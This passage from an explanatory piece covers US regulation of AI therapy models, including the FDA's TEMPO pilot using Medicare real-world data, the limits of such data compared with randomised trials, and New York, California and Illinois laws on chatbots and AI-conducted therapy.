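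The FDA is also running a pilot, TEMPO, that exempts selected digital health devices from some requirements before sale while their makers collect real-world data. It named the first participant in July 2026. Reuter (2026), in *FDA names Dexcom as first participant in digital health pilot*, reports that the data will come through Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans. Real-world data could eventually include as many patients as a trial of suicide attempts needs. But the early patients of an autonomous therapist model would face the risk that trials are meant to limit, and without random assignment it would be hard to tell whether the model had helped them.

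Some states have acted sooner. New York and California passed laws in 2025 that require companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Such a protocol deals with crises the chatbot recognises, and doesn't require evidence that users get better. Illinois went further in August 2025, banning AI from conducting therapy but allowing licensed therapists to use it for administrative work. Under that law, a model trained on simulated patients could not treat people in Illinois on its own, even after a successful trial.
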